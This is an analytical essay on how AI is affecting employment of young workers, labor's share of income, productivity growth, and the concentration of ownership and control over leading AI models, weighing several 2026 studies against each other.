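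They also explain why a general hiring freeze could appear to target young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Every older group gains as many people from the group below as it loses. The job postings for junior and senior staff fell roughly in parallel, which fits this explanation better than the idea that AI replaces only juniors.

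Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by adjusting for them. In this comparison, which uses firms observed since 2018, the figures show how much less employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
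| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on pre-2020 rate changes that mainly affected goods producers, so it may understate the effect on office work. Tucker (2026) used a different method in *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau paper, and concluded that monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment.

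Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation matters much more. It cuts the gap by about half and leaves it only weakly significant. With all three adjustments, the gap could be zero. If something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But AI may be best at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate with this data, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. Exposed jobs also declined among occupations with few graduates, which supports the case that AI played a role.

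The pandemic had already affected the comparison. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020, then lost about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom, and by November 2022 the gap between the two groups had returned to its 2018–2019 level. The other 17 points were lost later, so the end of the boom does not explain them.

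Remote work may explain part of the rise in unemployment among young college graduates. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) found that average unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% before the pandemic (2017–19) to 3.7% after it (2022–25), while the rate for older graduates fell slightly. The rise was concentrated in jobs that people can do from home, and they estimate that remote work explains 64% of it up to 2024. At one large company, they found that people who sat apart from their colleagues received less feedback, and that distributed teams hired more experienced workers.

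Jobs that people can do remotely are often jobs that language models can help with, so the two explanations are hard to distinguish. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a gap within jobs that people can't do from home, which is evidence that remote work isn't the full explanation. A comparison of averages that ends in 2024 also does little to explain why the gap has widened since.

AI could hurt young applicants without replacing any of them. In a St. Louis Fed study, *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, Rodgers and Kassens weighed five possible causes of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 and attributed roughly a third of it to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. Employers who ask for these skills expect more of first-time applicants, but they may be hiring as many people as before.

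### Why other records give different answers

The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew to 13 percentage points in the payroll data, but only to about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey estimate is uncertain enough that the true gap could be zero.

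The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23 and 21 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where, in the survey, exposed young workers did better than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the difference. Still, 19% probably overstates what happened to young workers nationally, though the figure for white-collar industries seems reliable.

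Tucker's results are closer to the payroll study. In government records that link employers to their workers, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth of industries and states. Hiring dropped soon after ChatGPT's release. But these records group workers by industry, so they don't distinguish a bank's programmers from its tellers.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026, when agents were much more widely used, compared with the previous four summers. Nor did it find a significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't yet looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion. This is good evidence against a sudden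 collapse in graduate employment that year, but weaker evidence against a slow decline since 2022, because the earlier summers would already include part of that decline.

A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may also take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in the exposed occupation without raising unemployment. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau paper, suggests that this happens. New graduates from the majors most exposed to AI initially had employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Payroll records show little change in pay because they follow jobs. The Census paper follows graduates, including those who ended up in worse jobs, so its results bear more directly on the distribution claim.

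Other studies look for AI's effect by comparing employers that adopt it with those that don't. Iscenko and Curto Millet describe one by Humlum and Vestergaard, who used detailed Danish records and found effects on earnings and hours so close to zero that they called them "precise zeros". Early-career employment fell in Denmark too, but AI did not appear to be the cause. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people in France fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

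Comparing firms avoids some of the problems with exposure scores, but companies that adopt AI may already be growing faster or be better run. Such comparisons can also miss market-wide effects, for instance if adopters take customers from rivals, which then stop hiring.

Edlich and Slok of Apollo, an investment company, report the reverse of the payroll result in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They find that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in heavily exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest among service workers, at 24.3%. It would be odd for language models to affect service workers most, so something else may have affected low-wage pay in those years.

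None of these designs can isolate the effect of agents. Exposure scores cover everything a language model might do, and the decline among young workers began when the main product was a chat assistant. Agents may have helped widen the gap in 2025 and 2026, but better chat assistants or the continuing effects of a weak hiring market may have done so too.

### Labor's share and output per hour

The same problem appears in national figures. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income the economy produces. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year that this share falls below half since records began in 1929.

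The distribution claim predicts a fall like this, but many other things could cause one. Workers' share of income was falling long before language models, and it can fall without any company replacing workers. Data center construction, for example, could lower it. Jason Furman, formerly the chief economic adviser to President Obama, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that this construction has so far raised US output by about 0.3%. If workers got half of all income before, and only a tenth of the extra 0.3%, their share would fall from 50% to about 49.9%, though nobody had lost a job or taken a pay cut. AI would have caused the fall through investment in data centers rather than by replacing workers.

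Productivity has grown at an ordinary pace. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). That was at the low end of the range for the past two years, when agents became widely available. If agents had already transformed the economy, growth should have sped up.

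Smaller gains could easily go unnoticed in that figure. In a survey for *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026), 16% of US employees said they used AI at work every day, and 53% said at least a few times a year. If the daily users were otherwise typical workers and each became 5% more productive over the year, output per hour would rise by 0.8%. Productivity growth often varies by that much for unrelated reasons, and even a clear rise wouldn't show whether the daily users were chatting with AI or running agents.

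Companies have also adopted AI only partially. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. In *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026), 37% of the companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. A company that tried AI once and one that rebuilt its business around it can both count as users, so these surveys measure how widely AI has spread better than how much work it does.

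Furman estimates that the investment boom and the accompanying rise in the stock market have added a total of about 0.6% to output. The effect is small for such a large boom because most of the money goes on imports. The boom is also poor evidence about productivity, since building a data center adds to output whether or not anyone later does useful work with it. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

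### When automation pays, and when it might pay more

Acemoglu expects the gains to stay small. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, he estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.55% over a decade and that companies would profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term. He still attributes this to so-so automation, and adds that the cost of fitting a machine into a business can cancel out a small advantage.

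A rough calculation shows how the two estimates fit together:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks automated × average cost saving on them

A productivity gain of 0.55% from 5% of tasks implies an average cost saving of 11% on those tasks. If companies automated 30% of tasks and halved the cost of each, the gain would be 15%. The dispute is therefore about how many tasks agents can take over and how cheaply, and both have been changing fast.

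Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that AI was not yet good at hard tasks, and that huge gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence. Five months later, Understanding AI reported that Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which makes his first point look too broad. That point holds up better for work that is hard because it depends on context, such as deciding which research to trust, where agents still make poor judgments. His estimate will be hard to check for years, because 0.55% spread evenly over a decade is about 0.05% a year, far too little to notice in a figure like 2.1%.

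He thinks AI that lets people offer something new would bring larger gains. His example is podcasts, which greatly expanded demand for news. Brynjolfsson makes the same argument about value, and so far the evidence for it is mostly examples. An MIT Sloan article on pro-worker AI describes a tool at Schneider Electric that helps technicians diagnose faults and halves the time they spend on maintenance reports. That saving is useful, but it is on existing work, and by the economists' own standard the tool would have to let technicians take on new kinds of jobs. Simon Johnson, one of those economists, says in the article that "replacing people with machines is just too easy". That would explain why good examples are scarce, but it is not evidence that they would be more profitable.

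Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) expect large gains from AI to arrive late. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* compares AI to electricity. Factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and productivity surged only after owners rearranged the machines and the work. In their view, most companies today use AI to speed up steps in a process designed for people, where a draft finished sooner still has to wait for the same approval.

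Reorganizing can make productivity look worse before it improves, a pattern called the J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 workers produces 100 units a year and moves ten of them to redesigning its work around agents. Output falls to 90 units, and because the firm doesn't sell the new process, measured productivity drops 10%. If the new process later lets the same 100 workers produce 130 units, measured productivity jumps 44%. Both figures are misleading because the firm was building something valuable in the first year and using it in the second.

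Rothschild and colleagues name four obstacles: people don't yet trust agents with real authority, company data is hard for machines to use, work still passes through screens and forms made for people, and managers would rather improve an existing business than risk it. They expect established companies to put off the change until a new competitor forces it. The first three obstacles resemble gaps in the infrastructure that Jordan thought intelligence alone would not provide.

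If this argument is right, productivity should be weak now, but the same is true if agents aren't very useful. Without a date for the gains, supporters could still defend the argument after ten more slow years. It would be easier to test by comparing companies that have reorganized with similar companies that have only bought the tools. Software is the natural place to start, because Rothschild and colleagues think reorganization has begun there.

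Their account also complicates the value claim. They treat augmentation as the first and most limited stage, automation as a transition, and the redesign of whole activities as the source of the largest gains. Brynjolfsson's Amazon example would fit their last stage better than their first. If they are right, the choice between assisting workers and replacing them matters less for total output than a company's willingness to change what it does, though it may still matter a great deal for who gets paid.

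### Who owns and directs the leading models

In 2021, Siddarth and colleagues put Microsoft's funding of OpenAI at nearly $7 million per employee. In March 2026 OpenAI announced $122 billion in committed funding, and the Financial Times reported that month that it had about 4,500 employees. That is about $27 million per employee, or about four times the 2021 figure.

The comparison is rough because the first figure covers a single investor, while the second covers a round that many investors will pay over time. The ratio measures how much capital the work requires rather than who has power over it, but it fits their forecast of heavy spending on machines and few people involved.

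Voting rights bear more directly on who decides. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan for going public. A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a holding company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote through a single share. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

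Such a structure can protect a company from shareholders who want it to cut corners on safety. But people who buy most of the stock could not outvote seven founders, and the millions of people whose work the models affect have no vote. Siddarth and colleagues therefore have a strong case that decision-making is concentrated, but a weaker case that the pursuit of autonomous general intelligence is the cause. As Fortune's headline implies, founders of social media and car companies kept control by similar means, and they weren't all pursuing that goal.

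Access, by contrast, has widened. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). AI has also become much cheaper to use. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

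But those prices are for a fixed level of ability. Last year's best performance is now cheap and often available from several sellers, while the newest models still come from the handful of companies that can afford to train them. A small firm that competes on price may need only last year's performance, but a firm whose rivals have the newest agents may depend on those companies as much as before.

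Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, reduce that dependence more than low prices do. A company can run one on its own machines and modify it, and the developer can't later raise the price or withdraw it. The best of them are some months behind the leading closed models. They come mainly from Chinese companies, so they spread power between countries. They also give users an alternative to closed models, but new versions still depend on a few developers with enough money to train them.

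Agents could also concentrate power among the platforms where people buy and sell. Rothschild and colleagues warn that large platforms, if left alone, will tend to keep agents inside their own closed systems, lock in users and collect most of the gains. If an online shop can reach customers only through one company's shopping agent, that company can charge for access, much as an app store does. An open market in which any shop's agent can deal with any customer's agent would spread the gains more widely, but the firms best able to build one have the least reason to do so. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that the "enormous increase" in corporate power deserved more attention than debates about capitalism, though he gave no figures for the increase.

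Autonomy probably explains little of this concentration. Copilots and agents both run on large, expensive models, often the same ones from the same companies, so if development had stopped at copilots, mostly the same companies would probably own the technology. Agents may still add to these companies' power by taking over more decisions and a larger share of businesses' spending.
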